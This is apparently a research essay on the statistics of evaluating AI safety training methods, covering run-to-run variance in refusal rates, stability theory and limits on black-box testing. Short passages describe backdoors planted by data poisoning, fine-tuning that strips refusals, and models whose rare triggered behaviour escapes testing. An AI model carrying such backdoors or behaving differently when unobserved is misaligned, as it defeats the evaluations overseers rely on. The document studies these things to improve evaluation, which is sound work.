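A refusal rate lies between 0 and 100%, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. The inequality's limit is correct but too loose to be useful, since the actual standard deviation in this example is 3.44 points. As with the chatbot that refuses when the number of votes is odd, the limit is loose because the inequality adds up the effects of all 10,000 swaps as if they were separate.

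The assumption that every swap redraws the run is probably too strong, since late swaps may have little effect. If only a fraction f of swaps redraw the run and the others have no effect, the limit becomes σ√(nf). It would still be 109 points if one swap in ten redrew the run, and would fall to the true value of 3.44 points only if one in 10,000 did.

### Averaging over seeds

In principle, averaging the score over many seeds before comparing the two training sets leaves only the effect of the example's content. One of Elisseeff and colleagues' definitions uses this kind of average.

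Research on training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular examples, has run into the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from the initial weights and batch composition often hides the influence of a single example. An example's influence on a test result was consistent only in rare cases. *f-INE* (2025) also reports influence scores that change with the seed, and proposes a definition of influence that accounts for training randomness.

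*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of a retrained model as its average over seeds plus training noise. Every test question is run on the same trained model, so this noise is correlated across questions, and adding more questions doesn't average it out.

Averaging a measurement over seeds also hides any change in how much it varies between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this by defining an example's influence as its effect on the measurement's whole distribution over seeds.

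Measuring a seed-averaged effect takes many runs, even for a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT2-small, an early language model, that took 2,550 runs. The researchers picked 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different one of those examples. They deleted each example from its own batch, which shrank from eight examples to seven, and left the other batches unchanged. Elisseeff and colleagues proposed this empty-slot method.

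Fifty seeds would be far too few for a refusal rate that varies as much as Chang and colleagues' did. If the runs in each pair diverge completely, using the same seed for both gives no advantage, and the standard error of the average difference is 3.44 × √(2/50), or 0.69 points. For the Efron–Stein limit to guarantee a standard deviation of about 0.7 points with 10,000 examples, the typical effect of one swap must be no more than 0.01 points, which is too small for this experiment to detect.

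The number of runs needed to bring the standard error down to 0.01 points is

2 × 3.44²/0.01² ≈ 237,000

for each of the two training sets. Even then, the standard error would only equal the effect, so a clear result would take several times as many runs. At Chang and colleagues' cost of about 745 processor hours per pretraining run, the two sets would need over 350 million hours, all to measure the effect of one swap.

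Retraining on fresh samples takes far less compute because it measures the spread directly. Suppose a group trains 20 models, each with a new training set and a new seed, and finds a standard deviation of 3.44 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 2.6 to 5.0 points. That is imprecise but far more informative than a limit of 344 points.

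Chang and colleagues varied the seeds and the sources of their data, but they did not repeatedly sample safety examples from a single source, so their results do not show how much of the variation in refusal rates comes from the sample of safety data. Based on the training times they report, twenty post-training runs of one base model, each on a fresh sample, would take about 600 hours, less than one pretraining run.

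### One safety example that restores refusals

A single example can have a large and predictable effect if the model trains on nothing else. In *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers started with chatbots that usually refused harmful requests and removed this behaviour by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single request paired with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful instructions that the models failed to refuse.

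| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The changes are far larger than the usual differences between seeds. Zhang and colleagues explain them with gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. The gradients for safe answers lie mostly along a few directions that are nearly opposite to the gradients for harmful answers. A small change to the weights along these few directions can therefore undo much of the harmful fine-tuning.

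Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not measure replace-one stability, because its final training stage used only one example, which an algorithm selected from 256 candidates. In an ordinary mixture of 10,000 examples, the same refusal would supply one ten-thousandth of the training signal in each pass, and training would continue on other examples after it. The result shows how easily further training can switch refusals on or off, but it gives no reason to expect that removing one refusal from a large dataset would matter.

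The recovered models also kept their skill at the tasks Zhang and colleagues tested, such as database queries, school mathematics and summarising conversations. These tasks look nothing like harmful requests, so doing well on them is weak evidence that the models had not started to refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

### The last 1% of pretraining

The position of data in training can matter as much as its content. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. Each copy got a different kind of text: ordinary web text, filtered web text, mathematics, educational text, writing about how AI systems should behave, or safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers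 and critiques of them.

All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, they scored within about one point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Direct preference optimization on helpfulness data then weakened refusals in every copy. Averaged over three tests, refusal scores fell by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points, respectively.

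The same difference appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. A developer who compared the two copies only after supervised fine-tuning would have judged them equally safe. A safety score that stays the same when the data changes is therefore weak evidence of how the model will score after the next stage of training.

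Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal, compared with 35.9 for the copy trained on it first. Stability definitions that treat each position in the training set separately allow for such differences, but averaging over positions would hide them.

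The three seeds cover fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation. The small standard deviations therefore don't include any variation from repeating the last 1% of training, which could account for part of the gap between two copies. A similar experiment with a Pythia model makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance, since refusals fell by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. But the Pythia copies were not equally safe before preference training, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

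The advantage of the safety text also shrank when the final window was a smaller share of training. On the original model, it was 9.1 points before Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. For a model that had already trained on 504 billion tokens, it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. It was about 0.5 points for a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, where the same 500 million tokens were only about 0.01% of the total.

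More refusal does not necessarily mean a safer model. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests than the web-text copy, and when a classifier rated the harmfulness of their answers, the two copies differed at most weakly.

### Why average and worst-case stability disagree

Average stability describes examples that turn up by chance, while worst-case stability also covers examples that an attacker might write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added malicious documents to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The number of documents needed to create the backdoor stayed nearly the same as the training set grew, so they made up a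 smaller share of it. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

This result limits how stable such training can be in the worst case. If replacing k documents one after another changes a score by D points in total, at least one replacement must change it by at least D/k points. With invented figures of D = 50 and k = 100, the largest replace-one change is at least 0.5 points. This minimum stays the same as the dataset grows if D and k do not change. For n documents, the lowest bound that McDiarmid's assumption can then give on the standard deviation is 0.5 × √n/2, which is 250 points for a million documents.

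The score in this argument has to measure the backdoor itself. An ordinary refusal benchmark may not contain the input that triggers the backdoor, so the measured refusal rate could stay the same even if the model became unsafe.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 documents, and one rare kind of document moves the refusal rate by 20 points while all others have no effect. Scores can still be steady across random samples, because the samples almost never contain the rare kind. The Efron–Stein limit depends on how often a random swap adds or removes one of these rare documents, while the worst-case limit does not.

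| Swaps that change the refusal rate | Efron–Stein limit | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 points | 1,000 points |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.04 points | 1,000 points |

In the first row, about two in five training sets contain at least one of the rare documents, so the scores vary a great deal, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 swaps have no effect. In the second row, almost no training set contains one.

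Some average definitions of stability also miss changes because they measure them only on the example that was removed. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* proves this with a training method for three data points. Removing any point leaves the model's error on that point unchanged, so the method is perfectly stable by a common leave-one-out definition. Yet for each point, removing a certain other point changes the model's prediction. Likewise, removing a request from a chatbot's training data could leave its response to that request unchanged but alter its response to an unrelated one.

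A team can reasonably rely on average stability measured on a trusted source if it draws its training data at random from that source. This does not hold for a team that trains on web pages anyone can edit, because an attacker does not choose documents at random.

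## What can one run, or a few runs, prove about a method?

One run can prove that a training method can produce a model with a certain score, and one bad run can disprove a claim that the method always produces safe models. But a few runs can't prove that a method is safe on average unless researchers also assume something about how its runs vary. Without such an assumption, the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate training sets they have. New seeds are easier to get than new data, so researchers can at least estimate a method's average result across seeds on one fixed training set.

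A single run gives no estimate of the variance between runs, however many prompts the model answers. The usual estimate for R runs adds up the squared distances of their scores from the mean score and divides by R − 1, which for one run is zero divided by zero.

### Certifying a method without assumptions

Luo and Barber asked whether a cleverer procedure could learn more from limited data. Their analyst has N examples from some source and wants to know how well a method performs when it trains on n of them. The analyst can run the training program any finite number of times, with any seeds, on subsets of the data or on altered or invented examples, and can choose each run based on the previous ones. The analyst can also examine the trained models in full, but can't use knowledge of how the training program works. Luo and Barber call such a procedure a black-box test.

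The test certifies a method if it concludes that the method's average loss is below a threshold τ. Luo and Barber require it to certify wrongly with a probability of at most α, whatever the method and the data source. Its power is the probability that it certifies a method that really is below the threshold. According to their Theorem 2, the power is at most about

α × (1 + (τ − r)/(r_max − τ))^(N/n)

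where r is the method's true average loss and r_max is the loss of the worst possible model. The exact version uses a slightly larger τ, but the difference is negligible when N is in the thousands.

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a method's average rate of harmful compliance is below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying wrongly. The loss is 1 when a model complies with a harmful request and 0 when it refuses, so r_max is 1. A perfect method has an r of 0, so the limit becomes 0.05/0.9^(N/n).

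| Training sets the data could supply (N/n) | Highest possible power for a perfect method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 29 | 100% |

With one training set, the best possible test is hardly better than certifying 5% of methods at random. A few hundred test requests make almost no difference. With 10,000 training examples and 500 test requests from the same source, N/n is 1.05 and the limit is still 5.6%. Retraining a thousand times on subsets of those examples doesn't help either.

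### A method with a hidden flaw

To prove the theorem, Luo and Barber imagine a flawed copy of the good method. The copy trains exactly as the original does unless its training set contains one particular example, in which case it produces the worst possible model, such as one that complies with every request. A test can try only finitely many of the unlimited possible examples, so there is always one it would almost certainly never try.

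Now suppose this ruinous example appears in 10% of training sets. With 10,000 examples per set, that means about one example in 95,000 is ruinous. The flawed method's average rate of harmful compliance is then 10%, so a valid test can certify it at most 5% of the time.

The chance that the ruinous example is absent from all N of the analyst's examples is 0.9^(N/n). When it is absent, the flawed method behaves exactly like the good one in every run, so the test cannot distinguish them. The test therefore certifies the flawed method at least 0.9^(N/n) times as often as the good one. Since it may certify the flawed method at most 5% of the time, it can certify the good one at most 0.05/0.9^(N/n) of the time.

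A simple test comes close to this limit. The analyst divides the data into batches, each with n training examples and one test request, trains a model on each batch and counts how many models comply with their request. If there are 29 batches and no model complies, the method passes, because a method with an average compliance rate of 10% would produce this result only 4.7% of the time. With fewer batches, such a method would produce no compliance more than 5% of the time, so the analyst passes the method at random, with a probability chosen to keep the error rate at 5%. If there is only one batch and its model doesn't comply, that probability is 5.6%.

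To show that one model complies with fewer than 10% of harmful requests, a developer needs 29 randomly chosen requests, all refused. Showing the same for the method takes 29 training sets, with one model trained on each and one request per model, again all refused. In the worst case, each model either refuses everything or complies with everything, so more requests to the same model would add no information.

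A developer with only 10,000 examples could split them into 29 batches of about 340. But the result would apply to the method with 340 training examples, and batches that small would probably produce worse models. To extend the result to 10,000 examples, the developer has to assume that performance changes smoothly with the amount of data, an assumption Dietterich pointed out in 1998.

The situation is worse if the loss has no upper limit, as with the money that a misused model could cost its victims. Luo and Barber's Theorem 1 shows that no amount of data then raises the power above α, because an example can be so rare that the analyst would almost never see it, yet have a loss large enough to push the average over any threshold.

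### Reusing one dataset

Overlap between training sets limits how far K-fold cross-validation can make up for the shortage of data. Each of the K models leaves out a different part of the data for testing and trains on the rest. With five parts, any two models share three quarters of their training data.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) splits the variance of a cross-validation result into two parts, one from dividing the data at random and one from drawing a particular dataset. A balanced design such as K-fold can largely remove the variance from the random division. The variance from the dataset is the same for every design that trains on the same share of the data, however many models the researchers fit.

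Estimating that variance is also difficult. In 2004, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every data source. In *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013), Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues found that an unbiased estimate does exist for a related procedure that averages over every possible split. Their result covers methods without a random seed and requires a dataset of at least 2n + 2 examples, where n is the size of each training set. If each training set has 10,000 examples, the dataset needs at least 20,002.

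This result is compatible with Theorem 2, which allows a power of only 6.2% with that much data, because an unbiased estimate has to be right only on average. Suppose the flawed method produces a model that refuses everything unless the ruinous example is in its training data. In about 81% of datasets of this size, the example is absent, so every model scores perfectly, the estimated variance is zero, and a researcher with only that dataset would see no sign of a problem. In the other 19%, the estimate is on average about five times too large.

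### Assuming that the method is stable

Theorists have used stability to justify cross-validation without restricting how complicated the models are, as the survey *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes. But Luo and Barber's Theorem 4 shows that assuming stability usually doesn't get around Theorem 2. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and researchers assume only that β₂, the root-mean-square effect of removing one example, is at most 2/√n (0.02 for 10,000 examples) or some larger bound, the power limit is the same as with no assumption.

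Assuming that β₂ is below 0.02 does not rule out the flawed method, because that method is itself quite stable. Removing an example changes the method's behaviour only if that example is the ruinous one, which is true of about one example in 95,000. The loss then changes by 1, so β₂ is roughly √(1/95,000), or 0.003.

Testing one model is enough under a much stronger assumption, that β₂ shrinks faster than 1/√n. The flawed method doesn't meet this assumption, because one model in ten complies with everything, which gives its scores a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Luo and Barber describe a sharp transition, where assuming stability makes the problem no easier unless the method is so stable that its runs all score nearly alike.

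This does not conflict with the theorems that support cross-validation. Austern and Zhou (2020) give valid intervals for the method score, but they assume roughly the stronger kind of stability. Pierre Bayle and colleagues (2020) assume less, but their intervals cover only the average score of the K trained models.

### Comparing two methods

Researchers often want to know which of two methods is safer, rather than whether one of them meets a threshold. Luo and Barber turn this into the same problem by treating the two methods as a single method that returns a pair of models. If the new method's average loss is lower than the old one's by Δ, and the largest possible difference between two models is Δ_max, the power to show that the new method is better is at most about

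α × (1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n)

With one training set and a significance level of α = 0.05, the chance of confirming that a new method is better is at most 10%, even if the new method's models refuse every harmful request and the old one's comply with every request. If the improvement is five percentage points, the chance is at most 5.25%. The analyst would need enough data for at least 48 training sets to have a 50% chance of confirming an improvement of that size.

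Again, the reason is that the new method may have a hidden flaw. Suppose that on one training set out of 21, the new method produced a model that complied with everything, while the old method's model refused everything. That one result would cancel a five-point lead on each of the other 20. The limit stays the same if we assume that both methods are stable, or that the difference between them is, unless the assumed stability is extreme.

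Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers judge only the models they have trained. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) compared two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression whose penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Cross-validation gave accurate confidence intervals for the error of a single version, but its intervals for the difference between the two missed the true value far too often.

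As the amount of data grows, the two versions become more alike, so the difference between their losses varies less across test cases. Replacing one training example also changes that difference less. Bayle and colleagues measure instability by multiplying the mean squared effect of one replacement by n and dividing by the variance across test cases. As n grows, this ratio approaches zero for a single version but grows at least as fast as √n for the comparison, so more data makes the problem worse. A group that compares two nearly identical settings of a deception probe can't rely on an interval for the difference just because the same kind of interval works for each probe.

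### Testing for stability

If researchers can't take stability for granted, they might try to test for it. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that this is about as hard. They call a method stable if removing one training example changes a prediction by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. If the true probability is δ*, the power to certify stability is at most

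α × ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^K

where K is roughly the number of separate training sets the data could supply. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and a perfectly stable method, one training set again gives 5.6%. The best possible test then needs only two runs, one with all the examples and one with an example missing. Any further runs on that data would add nothing.

Limited computing time has the same effect as limited data. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, proved that the formula also holds when K is the number of full-size training runs, even if the data is unlimited. With five retrainings, a test's power is at most 8.5%. The proof uses a method that behaves erratically only with some seeds. For example, a method that behaves normally with 90% of seeds and erratically with the rest has a 59% chance of looking normal in all five runs.

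With little data, the only general way to certify stability is to try every possible example. That could work if each example were a few yes-or-no answers, but a ten-token request from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10^50 forms.

A limit of δ = 0.1 would also be far too weak for safety scores. With 10,000 examples, the stability bound guarantees a standard deviation of at most one point only if removing an example flips at most one answer in 100 million. Certifying this would take about 300 million pairs of runs with no flips.

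Testers gain almost nothing from knowing that the finished models are simple. Kim and Barber show that essentially the same limit applies even if the method always returns linear models and the testers can read every weight. Researchers can prove that a regularised linear probe is stable because they know how it is fitted, but that proof doesn't cover a linear probe fitted by an unknown procedure.

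Both papers suggest easier problems. Luo and Barber propose studying methods that are only partly a black box, such as a complex system that builds features for a simple regression. A deception probe is one example, because the language model supplies the activations and logistic regression classifies them. Kim and Barber propose testing whether a method is stable around the dataset that researchers actually have, by redrawing only the last example. They expect this may be easier, but leave the question open.

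### What more seeds can establish

Researchers who can't collect more data can still draw as many seeds as their computing budget allows. Runs on one training set with new seeds are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average of that distribution is the fixed-data method score. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of R runs is off by t or more to

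2 exp(−2Rt²)

whatever the shape of the distribution. Setting this to 0.05 with t = 0.1 gives R = ln(40)/0.02, or 184.4. So 185 runs are enough to estimate the fixed-data method score to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

Far fewer runs are enough if the scores follow a bell curve. The last column of this table is based on a bell curve with an observed standard deviation of 3.44 points, the figure Chang and colleagues found for refusals of jailbreaks.

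| Runs | 95% margin with no assumption | 95% margin with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±96 points | ±31 points |
| 3 | ±78 points | ±8.5 points |
| 5 | ±61 points | ±4.3 points |
| 20 | ±30 points | ±1.6 points |
| 185 | ±10 points | ±0.5 points |

Assuming that results follow a bell curve reduces the number of runs needed for a ten-point margin from 185 to three, but researchers can hardly check that assumption with a few runs. Suppose nine seeds in ten produce a model that refuses about 92% of harmful requests, and one in ten produces a model that refuses none. The true average is about 83%. Five runs have a 59% chance of including no bad seed, in which case the researchers would report an average near 92% with a margin of a few points.

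Chang and colleagues needed roughly 30 processor hours to post-train a 1-billion-parameter model, so 185 post-training runs would take about 5,600 hours. Repeating the pretraining for each run would raise the total to about 143,000 hours. Even then, the average over these runs would apply to only one training set.

### Is the standard too strict?

These theorems apply to tests that must be valid for every conceivable method, including one that a single training example can switch from perfectly safe to completely harmful. Real training doesn't seem to be that sensitive. Even in the face-matching experiment in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, removing one photograph barely changed the network's accuracy. A researcher who has seen many similar fine-tuning runs differ by a few points has good reason to expect the next one to differ by a similar amount.

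That is a fair objection to treating the theorems as a reason to ignore small experiments. But it doesn't refute the theorems, because the researcher's confidence comes from other experiments, not from the few runs at hand. Luo and Barber leave open which mild assumptions would make a powerful test possible.

Any flaw that varies between training sets, does serious harm and happens to be absent from the researchers' own set would have the same effect as a single strange example. Suppose one annotation company in ten labels many harmful requests as harmless. A group that hired one of the other nine could retrain its model on the same labels indefinitely without discovering the problem.

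How reasonable it is to assume a bell curve therefore depends on the behaviour. The assumption is much easier to defend for the average refusal rate after a kind of fine-tuning that researchers have repeated many times than for misbehaviour that spreads in some runs but not others, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

Another response is to judge the trained model instead of the method. Trippe, Deshpande and Broderick (2021) make a similar argument in statistics. In *Confidently Comparing Estimates with the c-value*, they argue for choosing between two estimates by how well each does on the dataset at hand, instead of by average performance over all the datasets that might have occurred. In one of their simulations, the estimator with the lower average loss did worse on nearly 70% of datasets.

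Refusal rates could behave the same way. Suppose method A always produces a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, while method B produces one that refuses 92% in seven runs out of ten and 70% in the other three. Method A has the higher average, 90% against 85.4%, but method B produces the model with the higher refusal rate in 70% of runs. A developer who has trained one model with each method and found that B's model refuses 92% should prefer that model if only refusals matter. A researcher recommending a method to others should prefer A, because someone using B might get a bad run. The developer can measure the refusal rate directly, whereas Trippe and colleagues need a special statistic because the true losses in their problems are unknown.

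Even a single model's risk can be hard to estimate from tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that behave differently under some condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If one test prompt in 500 meets the condition, a test of 500 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. Srivastava proves that no method of testing a model purely through its outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use when the condition is expected to come up only about once in the test.

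## How many runs, and of what kind, does a claim about a method need?

Testing whether one model is safe doesn't require retraining it, but testing a claim about a training method takes several runs, each repeating everything the claim covers. If scores vary between runs as much as they did for Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, detecting a five-point difference between two methods takes about eight runs of each. One run of each can be enough when the difference is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

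### Matching the runs to the claim

| Claim | What researchers must redraw | What they may keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This model is safe | Test prompts and sampled responses | The model |
| This method produces safe models from this data | Every seed the method uses | The training set |
| It does so with similar data | Seeds and training set | The source of the data |
| It does so on other base models | Seeds, training set and base model | The method |

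The first three rows correspond to the model score, the fixed-data method score and the method score. The fourth applies to methods that start from an existing base model, such as a new kind of refusal training. If the proposed method is a whole pipeline that starts from raw text, it includes pretraining, so the second row already requires new pretraining runs.

Extra runs can't reveal the effect of anything that stays fixed across them. Suppose a method's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points across training sets and 3 points across seeds. If a group trains R models with different seeds on one training set, its estimate of the method's score has a standard error of √(4 + 9/R) points. That is 3.6 points for one run and 2.2 for ten, and it never falls below 2.

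The third claim also depends on what "similar" means. A fresh sample from the same source supports a claim only about that source. When Chang and colleagues switched to safety data from other sources, refusals changed far more than they did with new seeds.

### Pretraining runs and post-training seeds

Researchers are often tempted to repeat only the cheap stage of training. The nested formula shows what they lose. If they use B base models and post-train each one with P seeds, the standard error of the average score is the square root of

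σ²(base)/B + σ²(post)/(BP)

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak scores have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between base models trained with the same data recipe and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Averaging over more post-training seeds reduces only the error that comes from differences between those seeds.

| Base models | Post-training seeds on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
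| 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs therefore give a better estimate than any number of models from one run. But if the claim is only about post-training this base model, the first term drops out, and four seeds give a standard error of 2.1/√4, or about 1 point.

Extra post-training seeds can still save compute when pretraining requires a lot of it. With these standard deviations, and Chang and colleagues' figures of 745 processor hours per pretraining run and 30 per post-training run, about four post-training seeds per base model reach a given standard error in the fewest hours. For example, two base models with four seeds each take 1,730 hours and give a standard error of 2.05 points. Three base models with one seed each take 2,325 hours and give nearly the same precision. However,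 two base models provide very little information about how much base models vary.

### Detecting a difference between two methods

When two methods get one run each, both scores contain retraining noise. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or 4.9 points. Two runs of the *same* method would differ by up to 1.96 times that, or 9.5 points, 95% of the time, so a smaller gap between two methods could come from retraining alone.

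To plan a study, researchers also need to decide how often they want to detect a real difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per method is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. With σ = 3.44, the formula gives the following numbers.

| True difference (points) | Runs per method |
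|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 1 | 186 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes that the standard deviation is known and that the scores follow a bell curve. If the group has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, it needs nine runs per method instead of eight to detect a five-point difference.

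A permutation test, like the one Jose and Stastny used, doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but it needs a minimum number of runs to reach a given p-value. There are 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three. Even if all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, a test that allows for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

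The margin of error also depends on how researchers divide the runs between methods. If they train their new method R times but a rival method only once, the standard error of the difference is 3.44 × √(1 + 1/R). The 95% margin is then 7.8 points with three runs of the new method, and it cannot fall below 6.7 however many they add. Two runs of each method also give a margin of 6.7 points.

### An uncertain standard deviation

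Few groups know their method's standard deviation in advance, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of it. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. In *GlucoPRISM* (2026), which describes a model of blood glucose readings, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.15 across three pretraining seeds and 0.53 across six. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a group that relied on the first estimate would plan about a twelfth as many runs as a group that relied on the second.

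*GlucoPRISM* nevertheless bases its significance tests on three seeds, to match the number run for each rival method. Comparing averages doesn't require equal numbers of seeds, and the larger set gives a better estimate of the noise.

Researchers who test several variants can pool their estimates of the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested design features of leading models in small language models, training 15 configurations twice each and a sixteenth five times. Half the squared difference between two runs of one configuration is a very rough estimate of the variance. The researchers combined 15 such estimates with the variance among the five repeats and got a standard deviation of 0.0036 in the models' loss. If every configuration is equally noisy and the errors are independent, this is about as reliable as an estimate from 20 runs of one configuration. When they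 had only one seed per configuration, they had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects, which gave 0.0102, nearly three times as much.

The same design makes each run more informative. Every feature was on in half of the configurations and off in the other half, so all the runs help to estimate every feature's effect. A safety team could test five possible improvements this way with 32 models, comparing 16 with each improvement against 16 without it. With 3.44 points of noise per model, the standard error of each effect would be 3.44 × √(2/16), or 1.2 points. If the team instead split the 32 models among a control group and five variants with one improvement each, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. The combined design measures each improvement's effect averaged over combinations of the others, so the team would need to check whether some combinations behave differently.

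A pooled variance estimate can also be used for conditions that had only one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates the variance between seeds from conditions with several seeds and adds it to the error bars of conditions with one. This assumes that the single-seed conditions vary as much as the others. That is sensible for similar conditions, but it would be risky if one kind of training made every model slightly worse while another made a few models much worse.

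### When one run is enough

One training run is enough to decide whether to release the model it produced, so the developer's effort is better spent on more prompts, stronger attacks and better judging.

One run can also support a claim about a method if the effect is far larger than the noise seen in comparable experiments. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chatbots so that internal signs of recognising harm would also trigger a refusal. They attacked each model with four kinds of jailbreak and had another language model rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 43.0 to 9.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

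The smaller of these drops is 34 points, almost ten times Chang and colleagues' 3.44. Even if HARC's runs varied three times as much as theirs, a drop that large would be unlikely to come from the choice of seed alone. Chua and colleagues also trained their method with three seeds and found little variation.

The HARC paper ran every rival method only once. On Llama, HARC scored 9.2, compared with 12.0 for Circuit Breakers, 7.8 for RepBend and 6.7 for direct preference optimization. Some of these differences are small, and with one run per rival they don't establish a ranking. HARC's advantage on harmless requests is much clearer, since it refused 3.5% of the XSTest prompts and RepBend refused 87.8%.

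More seeds would not make every comparison fair. On Qwen, Circuit Breakers scored 50.9 and HARC 13.3, a gap far larger than seed noise would explain. But the settings that worked for Circuit Breakers on Llama trained the Qwen model too weakly. Chua and colleagues increased the training and tried other settings, but got only a partial improvement. If better settings exist, repeating the run with new seeds would not find them.

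Their tests on different base models are better evidence of how widely the method works. They also trained Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, whose scores fell by 55 and 38 points. If the four models were a random sample of base models, the 95% interval for the average reduction would be 28 to 60 points. But the four models come from only two families, so the evidence is much stronger for other Llama and Qwen models than for models from other families. A group that can do only four training runs can often learn more about how widely a method works by training four base models once each than by training one base model four times.

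### A three-seed comparison

A fairer comparison repeats the rival method too. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its method alternately trains two language models, an attacker that learns to rewrite requests as jailbreaks and a defender that learns to resist them while still answering harmless requests. The paper compares this method with MAGIC, an earlier one of the same type, using three seeds for each.

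| Measure | MAGIC, mean ± standard deviation | DACE, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 19.7 ± 1.6% | 6.9 ± 0.7% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.2 ± 0.5% | 94.1 ± 0.2% |

The WildJailbreak gap is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 16 points, so seed noise probably doesn't explain it. Yu and colleagues treat the XSTest difference as noise and conclude only that the two methods did about equally well.

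Training with several seeds settled the comparison between DACE and MAGIC for only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one judge, and both choices affect the result. DACE's advantage on WildJailbreak was only 0.1 points on Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues trained DACE once on each of those two models and took MAGIC's scores from the earlier paper. The 12.8-point advantage on Qwen2.5-7B is therefore good evidence for that model, but poor evidence that the method has a similar advantage in general.

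The judge in the table, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the training reward, so the defender had been trained to score well on it. Yu and colleagues rescored one DACE model with two other judges and compared the results with MAGIC's published ones. With WildGuard as the judge, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against DACE and 46.7% against MAGIC. With GPT-4o, the figures were 25.7% and 26.2%. So the gap could be 21 points or half a point, depending on the judge. Scoring thirty more seeds with Qwen3Guard would have made the estimate of the original gap more precise, but it would not have shown that the gap depends on the judge.

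### Developers who can afford one full run

A developer who can pretrain only one very large model can still repeat the post-training, but the repeats give no evidence about how another pretraining run might have turned out.

A developer can get some of the missing evidence by training many small models with the same method, measuring how much their safety scores vary, and using the result as a guide to the large model. This approach has some support, since Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained models differed in their jailbreak weaknesses by similar amounts at all three sizes they tested.

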